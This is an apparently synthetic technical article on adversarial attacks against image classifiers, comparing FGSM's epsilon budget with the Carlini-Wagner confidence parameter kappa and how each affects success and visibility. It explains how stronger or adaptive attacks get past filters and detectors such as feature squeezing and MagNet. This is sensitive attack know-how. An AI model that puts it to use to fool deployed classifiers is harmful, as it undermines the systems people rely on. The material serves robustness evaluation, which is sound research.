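# Attack strength and perceptibility in tests of adversarial defences: FGSM epsilon and the CW confidence parameter

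## The two strength settings and the attacks they belong to

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make the model give a wrong answer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave what became the standard illustration. GoogLeNet, a neural network that classifies images, correctly labelled a photograph of a panda, but labelled it a gibbon after a change too small for a person to see.

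The usual way to test a defence against such inputs is to attack it, and the tester has to choose how strong the attack should be. In the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), strength is set by the perturbation budget, epsilon, which is the largest change the attack may make to any pixel value. In the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, it is set by the confidence parameter, kappa, which is how far the wrong class must lead the next class. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, raised both settings in the same set of experiments. Raising either makes the attack more likely to succeed and the change easier to see. But the two settings measure different things, and no formula converts one into the other.

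### Measuring the change to an image

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, with one per pixel for greyscale and three per pixel for colour. Distortion is the size of the difference between the original list and the altered one, and it is commonly measured with one of three norms. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to the numbers. The L2 norm, or Euclidean length, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change.

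Suppose a greyscale patch has four pixels with values 100, 120, 200 and 50 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). One attack changes every pixel up or down by 8 (0.031), producing 108, 112, 208 and 58. Another changes only the first pixel, by 32 (0.125). The figures in brackets give the same changes on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Norm | Every pixel moves by 8 | One pixel moves by 32 |
|---|---|---|
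| L1 | 32 (0.125) | 32 (0.125) |
| L2 | 16 (0.063) | 32 (0.125) |
| L-infinity | 8 (0.031) | 32 (0.125) |

The L1 norm is the same for both changes, while the L-infinity norm differs by a factor of four. If all n values in an image change by epsilon, the L-infinity norm is epsilon, but the L2 norm is epsilon times the square root of n, so it grows with image size. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 values per image, an epsilon of 0.3 allows an L2 distortion of up to 8.4. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each, an epsilon of 8/255 allows up to 1.74. L2 figures from different datasets are therefore not comparable.

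Confusing pixel scales causes many avoidable errors. Image files usually store whole numbers from 0 to 255, while most attack code uses a scale from 0 to 1, on which one step in the file's values is 1/255, or about 0.004. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used an epsilon of 0.3 for MNIST and 8 for CIFAR-10. The 8 means 8/255, or about 0.03, so the CIFAR-10 budget is about a tenth of the MNIST budget.

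Networks often rescale their inputs too. The panda example has an epsilon of 0.007, which is one step of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion. In *Adversarial Example Generation*, a PyTorch tutorial by Inkawhich (2018), the MNIST model receives pixel values minus 0.1307, divided by 0.3081, and the code reverses this rescaling before it adds the perturbation. If a tester left out that reversal, a nominal epsilon of 0.3 would change the original pixel values by only 0.092, and the reported strength would be more than three times too high.

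### Epsilon: FGSM, its iterative form and PGD

FGSM computes the altered image x' from the original x in one step:

x' = x + epsilon × sign(gradient of the loss at x)

Training reduces the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the true class a low probability. The gradient of the loss at x shows, for each pixel value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The sign function drops the steepness and keeps only +1 or -1. If the gradient over the four-pixel patch is 0.9, -0.02, 0.4 and 0.001, an epsilon of 8 gives changes of +8, -8, +8 and +8, which is the first attack in the table. The last pixel changes as much as the first, even though it hardly affects the loss. This step is the best possible within the limit if the loss is linear in the pixels, and an approximation to the best step otherwise.

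For a targeted attack, which seeks a particular wrong class, the formula uses a minus sign and the loss for the target class (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). In both targeted and untargeted attacks, the code then clips the result to the valid range, so a pixel at 252 can rise by only 3, to 255.

Iterative FGSM takes many small steps instead of one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced it as the "basic iterative method":

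x'(0) = x

x'(N+1) = clip( x'(N) + alpha × sign(gradient of the loss at x'(N)) )

Here alpha is the step size. After each step, the clip function keeps every pixel within epsilon of its original value and within the valid range. Kurakin and colleagues set alpha to 1 on the 0 to 255 scale. The number of steps was the smaller of epsilon + 4 and 1.25 × epsilon, which gives 10 steps for an epsilon of 8.

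Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update but projects onto the permitted set of changes instead of clipping. It usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and a tester can restart it several times and keep the best result. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 with an epsilon of 0.3, which is more than enough to reach the edge of the budget.

Their results also show why attack strength is separate from how well an attack searches. With epsilon, the permitted change, fixed at 0.3, FGSM reduced the accuracy of their own MNIST model to 95.6%, PGD with 40 steps to 93.2%, and PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts to 89.3%. A defence that looks good at some epsilon may therefore only have been tested with an attack that searches poorly.

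### Kappa: the CW attack and EAD

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, described attacks for several norms. The L2 version is the one that most later work means by "CW". For a chosen target class t, it looks for the image x' that minimises

(L2 distortion)² + c × f(x')

where

f(x') = max( largest other logit - logit of t, -kappa )

A logit is the model's raw score for a class, before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The first term in the objective keeps the change small. The second term rewards progress towards the target class, and the constant c sets the weight of this term.

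Suppose the model gives a picture of a cat the logits 9 for cat, 4 for dog and 2 for truck, and the target is dog. Then f is 9 - 4 = 5. As the attack alters the image, f falls, reaching 0 when the dog and cat logits are equal. If kappa is 0, f stops falling there, and the attack can then improve the objective only by shrinking the change to the image. The resulting image is just across the boundary between the two classes. If kappa is 10, f keeps falling until it reaches -10, when the dog logit exceeds every other logit by at least 10.

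Sharma and Chen describe kappa as a margin between predicted probabilities, but their formula uses logits. The margin must be in logits, because their kappa values run from 10 to 70 and two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Under softmax, a lead of 10 in logits makes the target class about 22,000 times as probable as the runner-up.

Kappa values can't be compared directly between models, because the scale of the logits differs. Carlini and Wagner tested their attacks on defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier one. At the setting they used, the absolute values of the logits in the distilled network added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in the ordinary network. A logit lead of 10 is therefore large for the ordinary network but very small for the distilled one.

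The constant c is not a strength setting, and the tester does not normally choose it. The attack runs a binary search for the smallest c that works, repeating the whole optimisation at each trial value. If c is too small, the distortion term dominates and the label never changes, while a c that is too large makes the attack succeed with a bigger change than it needed. A common default is 9 search steps starting from 0.001, with 1,000 iterations at each.

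The L2 attack writes each pixel as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and optimises w, which keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. Its changes can be so small that rounding pixels to whole numbers on the 0 to 255 scale would undo some of them, so Carlini and Wagner counted successes only after rounding.

The elastic-net attack (EAD), from Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, keeps the same f and adds a penalty on the L1 norm:

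c × f(x') + beta × (L1 distortion) + (L2 distortion)²

This is the CW objective when beta is 0. When beta is above 0, each step of the algorithm restores any pixel whose change is no larger than beta to its original value and shrinks the remaining changes by beta, so the attack alters fewer pixels but changes those pixels more. Chen and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST with randomly chosen target classes and kappa at 0. For the gradient attacks, they searched for the smallest epsilon that worked on each image. The table gives results for the L-infinity versions of those attacks and for the version of EAD that selects the successful image with the least L1 distortion.

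| Attack | Success rate | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42.5% | 127.2 | 6.09 | 0.296 |
| Iterative FGSM | 100% | 71.39 | 3.472 | 0.227 |
| CW | 100% | 22.46 | 1.972 | 0.514 |
| EAD | 100% | 14.11 | 2.211 | 0.768 |

Which attack distorts the image least depends on the norm. Iterative FGSM has the lowest L-infinity distortion, CW the lowest L2 and EAD the lowest L1. EAD's largest change to any one pixel averages about three quarters of the full range, but its total change is still the smallest.

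### A limit set in advance, or a margin demanded

Epsilon is the most an attack can change any pixel, and the tester fixes it before the attack runs. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full amount, while iterative attacks may change pixels by less. Distortion is an input to the test, and the result is whether the model fails.

The tester uses kappa to set the lead that the wrong class must reach, and the attack searches for the smallest change that produces it. The resulting distortion depends on the image, the model and the target class, and kappa does not limit it. With kappa fixed at 0, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack on MNIST needed an average distortion of 1.36 for the easiest target class, 1.76 for a random one and 2.60 for the hardest.

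Researchers still use this division. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark covering 102 attack implementations, sorts gradient attacks into fixed-budget methods, which maximise the error within a given epsilon, and minimum-norm methods, which find the smallest change that causes misclassification. CW is a minimum-norm method, but when kappa is above 0 it finds the smallest change that causes misclassification by a logit margin of at least kappa, so its distortion no longer estimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

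Testers can convert results between fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks. Searching for the smallest epsilon that works on each image turns FGSM into a rough minimum-norm attack. In the other direction, *σ-zero* (2024) presents an attack that minimises the number of changed features, and compares it with fixed-budget attacks by discarding every result above the limit.

Mądry and colleagues combined the two settings by using the CW loss in an attack with a fixed epsilon of 0.3. Raising kappa to 50 lowered their MNIST model's accuracy only from 94.0% to 93.9%, probably because a higher kappa normally strengthens the attack by increasing the distortion, which the fixed epsilon prevented.

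### Kinds of defence and kinds of attacker

Some defences retrain the model. The main example is adversarial training, which adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut an MNIST network's error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Other defences filter the input before the model receives it, such as by rounding pixel values to fewer levels or smoothing neighbouring pixels.

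Detectors reject adversarial examples rather than try to classify them correctly. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) describes a detector built from filters. It classifies each image with and without filtering, and rejects the image if the two outputs differ by more than a threshold, which is set to reject no more than 5% of legitimate images. Other detectors train a second network to recognise attacks. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reviews twenty defences that aim to classify adversarial examples correctly and five approaches to detection.

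A threat model states the goals and knowledge of the attacker that a defence is meant to resist, and the changes the attacker may make. Epsilon can serve directly as a limit on those changes, but kappa cannot because it does not bound them.

A targeted attack aims for a chosen wrong class, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. For an untargeted CW attack, f becomes the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, with a minimum of -kappa. Untargeted attacks succeed more easily, but the errors they cause can be trivial. Kurakin and colleagues point out that on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, success may only mean mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. They therefore also tested attacks that targeted the class the model considered least likely.

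On knowledge, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, separate three cases:

- An oblivious attack comes from someone who builds it on the undefended model and does not know that a defence exists.
- A transfer attack uses one model to attack another. In their version the attacker knows how the defence works but not its trained parameters, and so trains a substitute to attack first.
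- An adaptive attack uses full knowledge of the defence, usually through a new loss function that takes the defence into account.

The gap between the first case and the last can be very large. Carlini and Wagner studied a detector from Grosse and colleagues that gives the classifier an extra class for adversarial inputs. On MNIST it caught 98.5% of CW images built on the unprotected model. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack on the protected model, it succeeded every time, and the average L2 distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call resistance to oblivious attackers "an absolute bare-minimum" and see no justification for studying that threat model. By that standard, a sweep of epsilon or kappa in an oblivious attack tests only the bare minimum.

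### Attack success rate and robust accuracy

The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attacker meets the stated goal. In a targeted attack, the model must assign the image to the target class. If there is a detector, the image must also get past it. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack at a stated budget. Cinà and colleagues define the success rate at epsilon as the share of images for which the attack finds an adversarial example with a distortion of epsilon or less, and robust accuracy as 1 minus that rate.

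Subtracting accuracy under attack from 100% gives the attack's success rate only if both are measured on the same images. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model classified 87.3% of ordinary test images correctly, and 45.8% under 20-step PGD at 8/255. Over all test images, the success rate is 54.2%. Many papers attack only images that the model already classified correctly, which would make the success rate about 48%.

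Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, because a better attack might find adversarial examples that the first one missed. Success rates from different threat models are not comparable. For example, a 90% success rate for an oblivious, targeted CW attack at a kappa of 40 does not measure the same thing as a 90% success rate for adaptive, untargeted PGD at 8/255. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, applies this rule about threat models to attacks of every kind.

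## Why a stronger attack gets past a defence

Many defences move adversarial examples further from the original image without removing them. A stronger attack succeeds because it changes the image more. A linear model with two classes shows how much larger the change must be, because FGSM and the CW attack both have exact solutions for that model.

### The linear case

Suppose the true class leads the wrong class by g logits on the original image. Each pixel has a weight, the amount the lead grows when that pixel's value rises by 1, and w is the list of these weights.

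FGSM moves every pixel by epsilon in the direction that lowers the lead. Each pixel lowers it by epsilon times the size of its weight, so the total fall is epsilon times the L1 norm of w. The class flips once

epsilon > g / (L1 norm of w)

For a given L2 distortion, the lead falls fastest when each pixel changes in proportion to its weight, and it then falls by the distortion times the L2 norm of w. The CW attack has to remove the original lead g and build a lead of kappa for the wrong class, so it needs

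L2 distortion = (g + kappa) / (L2 norm of w)

At kappa 0 this is the distance from the image to the boundary between the classes. *DeepFool* (2015) derives the same distance and uses it in an attack that makes a new linear approximation of the network at each step.

An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If every weight has a size of 0.05 and g is 2, the L1 norm of w is 784 × 0.05 = 39.2, and the L2 norm is 28 × 0.05 = 1.4. FGSM then needs an epsilon of about 0.051, and CW at kappa 0 needs a distortion of about 1.43. Each pixel's change lowers the lead by only 0.0026 logits, but 784 such changes add up to 2.

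The two attacks produce the same image here only because the weights are all the same size. If half of them were 0.1 and the rest almost zero, FGSM would need the same epsilon and still cause an L2 distortion of 1.43, but CW would need a distortion of only 1.01.

These figures ignore clipping to valid pixel values. Goodfellow and colleagues describe MNIST images as essentially binary, so about half of the changes would push a pixel below 0 or above 1. If clipping blocked exactly half of them, epsilon would have to double to 0.102, and the CW distortion would rise to 2.02.

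Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a linear model, a logistic regression used to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% under FGSM with an epsilon of 0.25.

Both formulas divide by the size of the weights, so a defence that makes the model less sensitive to its input raises the strength an attack needs. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), stronger weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, reduced both a network's gradients and its error rate under attack. A larger input lowers the strength needed. According to *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), the effect of a fixed epsilon on a network with standard initial weights grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so four times as many pixels would double the effect.

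### Adding a filter

If a filter in front of the model cancels 60% of the attack's effect on the lead but leaves the original image's lead at 2 logits, the attack has to lower the unfiltered lead by 5 logits to bring the filtered lead to zero.

| | FGSM epsilon | CW kappa | CW L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.051 | 0 | 1.43 |
| Filter cancels 60% | 0.128 | 3 | 3.57 |

The values in the table are thresholds that the attack must exceed. In general, if a share s of the effect survives, epsilon must grow by a factor of 1/s, and kappa must exceed g × (1/s - 1). An image with a lead of 6 instead of 2 would therefore need a kappa above 9. Leads vary between images, which is one reason success rates usually rise gradually with kappa.

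If the model's logits were all ten times larger, the kappa threshold would rise from 3 to 30, but the FGSM threshold would stay at 0.128 because g and the weights would both grow tenfold.

### What the margin buys

Suppose a defence filters the image by replacing each pair of neighbouring pixels with their average. Where the model's weights for the two pixels have opposite signs, the attack raises one pixel and lowers the other, and averaging cancels both changes. If this is true of 60% of the pairs, the filter removes 60% of the attack's effect. Raising kappa makes all the changes larger, including those the filter cancels, until the remaining 40% of the effect is enough to change the classification.

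An attacker who knows about the filter can change only the pairs that survive it, which cuts the L2 distortion from 3.57 to 2.26 but leaves the largest pixel change at 0.128. Carlini and Wagner found an even bigger difference with a real filter, a blur that averages each 3 × 3 block of pixels. The blur undid 80% of low-confidence CW examples, and surviving it took about three times the distortion. When they treated the blur as an extra layer of the network and attacked through it, they needed no extra distortion. Raising kappa can therefore break a filter without showing how little distortion an informed attacker would need.

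**Crossing another model's boundary.** Two models trained for the same task have slightly different decision boundaries. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports measurements of this gap on MNIST. In the direction of the attack, the first model's boundary was an average L2 distance of 1.64 from the image, and the second model's was 0.32 farther. The gap grew to 0.63 when the second model was adversarially trained. A change that stops just past the first boundary will often fail on the second model, but the attacks in that study had a distortion of 5, more than enough to cross both.

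The direction of the perturbation matters as well as the distance. According to the derivation in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, the effect of an L2 attack on the second model is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients. If the cosine is 0.4 and the models are otherwise alike, the effect on the second model is 40% of the effect on the first, and kappa must again exceed 3.

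If the cosine is 0, no kappa is large enough to get past the defence. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* gives an artificial example close to this, in which two central pixels of each image of a 3 or 7 carry an extra pattern. A quadratic model learned to use the pattern but a linear model could not, and the changes that fooled one model did not fool the other.

This may help explain why results on transfer differ. Carlini and Wagner reached almost 100% transfer between two MNIST models at a kappa of about 20, but *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) found that raising kappa from 60 to 200 did not improve transfer to Amazon's AWS platform.

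Retraining a model also shifts its decision boundary, but an adversarial example far enough past the old boundary can still be past the new one. The defence in *Defending against Adversarial Attack towards Deep Neural Networks via Collaborative Multi-task Training* (2018) stopped adversarial examples close to the boundary but not those with a high kappa, so it relies on a separate detector to catch those.

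A stronger attack can get past the feature-squeezing detector by making the model's predictions before and after filtering agree. The detector's score is the sum of the absolute changes in the model's probabilities after filtering, and it runs from 0 to 2. The table gives this score for the worked example, with the same 60% filter.

| Kappa | L2 distortion | Wrong-class probability, unfiltered | Wrong-class probability, filtered | Detector score |
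|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.43 | 0.500 | 0.231 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 0.953 | 0.500 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 8.57 | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 15.71 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.002 |

Raising kappa from 0 to 3 lets the attack survive the filter but makes it easier to detect. The detection score falls only when the wrong class has a probability close to 1 both with and without the filter. At a kappa of 20, the wrong class leads by 20 logits unfiltered and 6.8 filtered, and softmax converts both leads to probabilities close to 1. A detector that compared logits instead of probabilities would still measure a difference of 13.2.

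Attacks on real networks need far smaller distortions than those in the table, because the logits of real networks change more steeply with the input. When Sharma and Chen raised kappa from 10 to 40 in untargeted CW attacks on MNIST, the success rate against this kind of detector rose from 0% to 87%, while the average L2 distortion rose only from 1.96 to 3.59.

### Where the linear picture fails

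Networks can be close to linear along the path of a successful attack. Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from each of 1,000 test images to its adversarial example, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that the target class's logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. But finding those adversarial examples had taken a long search. FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image, which may point in quite a different direction from the line to the adversarial example.

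*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) compared the directions that one-step and iterative attacks took on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. The average cosine similarity was 0.13, and only 0.02 for a version of the model trained on one-step attacks. That training had curved the loss surface sharply around each image, so the gradient there was a poor guide to the loss further away. It had not flattened the surface, since the average gradient was larger than in the ordinary model. As a result of the curvature, the trained model misclassified only 26.6% of one-step examples built from its own gradient, but 36.3% of examples transferred from another network, Inception v4.

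Sometimes an attack has no usable gradient. Carlini and Wagner found that a distilled network's logits were so large that the softmax probabilities rounded to 0 or 1, so the computed gradient was almost always zero. When the gradient is zero, so is its sign, and FGSM leaves the image unchanged at any epsilon. Dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax should have restored the gradient, but FGSM still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. Their own attack, which uses the logits directly, succeeded every time.

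Other defences reject large changes, so more strength can reduce the attack's success. MagNet uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. MagNet rejects images that differ too much from its training data and passes rebuilt versions of the rest to the classifier. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) ran oblivious CW attacks against it on MNIST in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*. Rebuilding repaired the small changes at low kappa, and the detector caught the large ones at high kappa. The defence was weakest at a kappa between 10 and 20, where neither part worked well, but CW still succeeded only about 10% of the time. Testing only at kappa 0 and 40 would have missed this weak point.

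The linear formula also has no upper limit, but a real attack can fail to reach the required margin. In *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018), transfer to a distilled MNIST network improved as kappa rose to about 50. Above that, success fell for all but the easiest targets because the attacks had difficulty reaching the required margin even on the undefended network.

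### A stronger setting or a better search

In the linear model, only a larger budget can improve on FGSM, but in a network a better search may also help. Suppose FGSM achieves 40% of the fall in the lead that is possible at each epsilon. It will then need an epsilon of 0.128 to match the best attack at 0.051, as if the model had the 60% filter. A tester who sees the model hold at 0.051 and fail at 0.128 can't tell whether the defence is cancelling most of a good attack or FGSM is achieving less than half of what its budget allows.

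To check whether the first attack failed because it searched badly, a tester can keep epsilon at 0.051 and improve the search with more steps, several random starts or a different loss. If the improved attack succeeds, the first search was inadequate, but if it also fails, the defence may be working.

An attack's success can depend heavily on its loss function. Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions on 1,000 MNIST examples. Two of them used the same formula, the gap between the highest score among the other classes and the target class's score, but one used probabilities as the scores and the other used logits. The attack succeeded 44% of the time with probabilities and 100% with logits for a target class of average difficulty, and 18% and 100% for the hardest targets.

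The near-linear path explains the difference. If the target's logit rises steadily along the path, its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at the original image and steep near the boundary. For a loss based on this probability, the average gradient was about 500,000 times smaller at the original image than at the adversarial example, so no single value of the constant c can suit both ends of the path.

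Tramèr and colleagues also strengthened FGSM by adding a small random step before the gradient step, to escape the sharply curved region around the image. The combined attack did significantly better than FGSM with the same total change to the image, on models with and without adversarial training.

An attack that works better on one model does not always transfer better to another. Tramèr and colleagues note that iterative attacks cause more errors than one-step attacks on the model used to craft them, but transfer less well. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), which covers 18 ImageNet models, iterative FGSM usually transferred better with fewer steps. *TREND* (2020) attributes the poor transfer of CW at kappa 0 to changes tailored to one network, and reports better transfer but greater distortion at a kappa of 30. A tester who attacks through a substitute model may therefore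 need a stronger setting even when the attack works very well on the substitute.

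## Why a stronger attack looks different from the original

Raising epsilon or kappa changes the image more, and larger changes are generally easier to see. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on image models, describes the conflict between success and invisibility as the main challenge in designing an attack. But the size of a change only partly determines what people see. Two changes with the same norm can look very different, and a change that few people notice can still turn a picture into one of another class.

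### What a budget does to the pixels

FGSM moves almost every value by the full epsilon, so its L2 distortion grows with the size of the image and is a poor guide to appearance. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) avoids the problem by using the average squared change per value. With values on a scale from 0 to 1,

PSNR = 10 × log10(1 / average squared change)

The result is in decibels (dB), and a higher figure means a closer match. If every value moves by epsilon, the formula becomes -20 × log10(epsilon). An epsilon of 8/255 then gives about 30 dB and an epsilon of 0.3 about 10 dB, whatever the size of the image. Each doubling of epsilon lowers the result by about 6 dB.

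Clipping makes the true figure for MNIST slightly better, by about 2.7 dB. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of attacks, FGSM had an average L-infinity distortion of 0.296. If every pixel moved that far, the L2 distortion would be 8.29, but they measured an average of 6.09, as if only 54% of the pixels had moved.

The L2 distortion of a CW image converts to PSNR in the same way. When Sharma and Chen raised kappa from 10 to 40 on MNIST, the average L2 distortion rose from 1.96 to 3.59, so PSNR fell from about 23 dB to 18 dB. Even at a kappa of 40, PSNR is higher than for FGSM at an epsilon of 0.3. But CW concentrates its changes on fewer pixels, and some of those pixels change by much more than 0.3.

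### Flat backgrounds and texture

Suppose every pixel in a patch of clear sky has the value 120 on the 0 to 255 scale. At an epsilon of 8, FGSM moves some pixels to 112 and others to 128, so neighbours that were identical now differ by 16. In a patch of grass, neighbouring pixels may already differ by 40 or more, and the same noise only alters the existing variation. Human vision responds mainly to local differences in brightness, so the noise is obvious in the sky but hard to see in the grass. Vision researchers call this effect masking.

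PSNR is the same for both patches. The structural similarity index (SSIM) does distinguish them, because it compares small patches of the two images for brightness, contrast and structure, then averages the results. It runs from -1 to 1, and identical images score 1. If the noise leaves a patch's average brightness unchanged and is unrelated to its pattern, the SSIM formula reduces to

SSIM = (2V + C) / (2V + epsilon² + C)

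V is the variance of the original patch, and C is a small constant that prevents division by zero, usually 58.5 for pixel values from 0 to 255. The table applies the formula to a perfectly flat patch and to a textured one with a standard deviation of 40.

| Epsilon | PSNR | SSIM, flat patch | SSIM, textured patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 42.1 dB | 0.94 | 0.999 |
| 4/255 | 36.1 dB | 0.79 | 0.995 |
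| 8/255 | 30.1 dB | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| 16/255 | 24.0 dB | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| 0.3 | 10.5 dB | 0.01 | 0.36 |

At an epsilon of 8/255, the textured patch's score is almost unchanged, while the flat patch's score falls by half. MNIST is an extreme case because most of each image is flat black. An epsilon of 0.3 covers the background with obvious grey speckle, although the digit usually stays legible.

### Noticing, suspicion and a change of class

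"Visible" can refer to three different thresholds:

- **The change is noticed.** Someone who compares the original with the altered image can see a difference.
- **The image looks suspicious.** Someone who sees only the altered image thinks that it has been tampered with.
- **The true class changes.** People no longer give the image its original label.

A recoloured wall may be obvious beside the original photograph but look ordinary without it. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing attacks with human viewers, allows for this in its definition of a successful attack. People must still give the altered image its original label and, on average, rate it about as real as unaltered photographs, but they need not mistake it for the original.

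A stronger attack can cross the thresholds in a different order from the list. For example, a digit 3 carefully redrawn as a 5 has changed class but may not look suspicious. An image with heavy grain looks suspicious long before anyone would label it differently.

### Why no classifier can resist an epsilon of 0.5

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, every value is within 0.5 of the midpoint. An attacker with an epsilon of 0.5 can therefore turn any image into the same uniform grey picture by setting every pixel to 0.5.

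A classifier has to give the grey picture some label. If that label is "cat", the classifier is wrong for every original that was not a cat. With ten equally common classes, robust accuracy at this budget therefore cannot exceed 10%, the accuracy of random guessing. A higher measured figure means the attack failed to find images that certainly exist. The argument does not cover detectors, which could reject the grey picture.

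On the 0 to 255 scale the required budget is 128, or 0.502, because there is no whole number exactly in the middle.

Some images reach this limit at a smaller epsilon. If two images of different classes differ by at most d at every pixel, the image halfway between them is within d/2 of both, and no classifier can label it correctly for both originals. Two hazy photographs with all their values between 0.3 and 0.7 differ by at most 0.4, so an epsilon of 0.2 is enough to turn both into the same image.

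The same reasoning gives a ceiling for L2 distortion. An image's L2 distance from uniform grey is at most half the square root of its number of values, which is 14 for MNIST and 27.7 for CIFAR-10. Kappa has no built-in limit, so a tester who raises it has to check the distortion against figures like these.

### Why equal norms can look unequal

A norm measures the size of the changes to an image, regardless of where they are or what pattern they form. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) compared attacked images with controls that had the same perturbation flipped from left to right. Flipping doesn't change any norm, yet the attacked images looked more distorted than the controls.

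The difference can be much larger when the change forms an object. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, at an L2 distortion of 19. They then added random noise of the same L2 distortion to the original, and describe the result as imperceptible. In a 224 × 224 colour image, a distortion of 19 could be a change of about 12 steps out of 255 in every value, or a change of 51 steps confined to a patch of 55 × 55 pixels, which is enough to draw an object.

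The L-infinity norm has the same weakness. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) showed 127 people one picture at a time and asked how much each picture had been altered. All the attacks had an L-infinity budget of 0.05. SimBA-DCT images received ratings close to those of the original images, but for SimBA and for the Square Attack, more than half of the participants called the alteration "very much visible".

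A user study in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared four attacks on models that process both images and text, all at an epsilon of 16 out of 255. Each of the 10 participants saw 40 images and had to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another, and about 30% from each of the remaining two. All 40 images were altered, although the participants believed that half were clean, so the percentages rank the attacks but do not give the share of altered images that people would catch.

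### What perceptual metrics measure and miss

SSIM accounts for masking, but testers often compute it on greyscale versions of the images, where it misses colour changes that leave brightness the same. Averaging can also hide a small, conspicuous mark. If 1% of the patches score 0 and the rest are untouched, the image still scores 0.99.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a trained neural network and measures the distance between the network's internal responses, weighting each feature. A score of 0 means no difference. DISTS (deep image structure and texture similarity) also uses a network's responses, but compares texture and structure separately. It is more tolerant than LPIPS when one patch of grass replaces a similar-looking one.

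These metrics can rank images differently by how close they are to the original. Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025) compared CW with *DASH*, a method that blends the outputs of several attacks, on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. Both attacks succeeded on 99.8% of images. CW had the better SSIM, at 0.954 against 0.932, but DASH had the better LPIPS, at 0.016 against 0.021.

All three metrics also compare an altered image with its original, so they are most useful for judging whether someone would notice the change when viewing the two side by side. They are less useful for judging whether the altered image would look suspicious by itself, and they do not test whether its class has changed. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a metric that reliably reflects class is as hard as solving the classification task itself. If a metric always placed an image closer to others of its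 own class than to any image of another class, anyone could use it to classify an image correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

### What people notice

Experiments with human viewers do not show a single epsilon at which changes become visible. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) describes an attack that adds noise to photographs to stop image generators from imitating the person shown. Volunteers looked for the altered image among photographs of faces. At an epsilon of 4/255 they did no better than chance, and at 8/255 they were right 60.8% of the time.

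In another part of the 2026 study of attacks on image-and-text models, participants labelled 25 altered and 25 clean images. They flagged 42% of the altered images at an epsilon of 16 and 27.4% at 8. These rates are hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, because someone who flags the same share of clean images cannot tell the two kinds apart. Accuracy on the clean images also fell at the lower epsilon, so participants were not simply becoming more reluctant to call an image altered.

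*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) showed eight participants one image at a time and asked whether it was original or modified. They judged 91.5% of the clean images to be original, but only 19.2% of the images altered by GI-FGSM, a variant of FGSM. The figure for DiffAttack, which alters images through a generative model, was 57.0%. The sample is too small for precise estimates, but differences this large are unlikely to come from chance alone.

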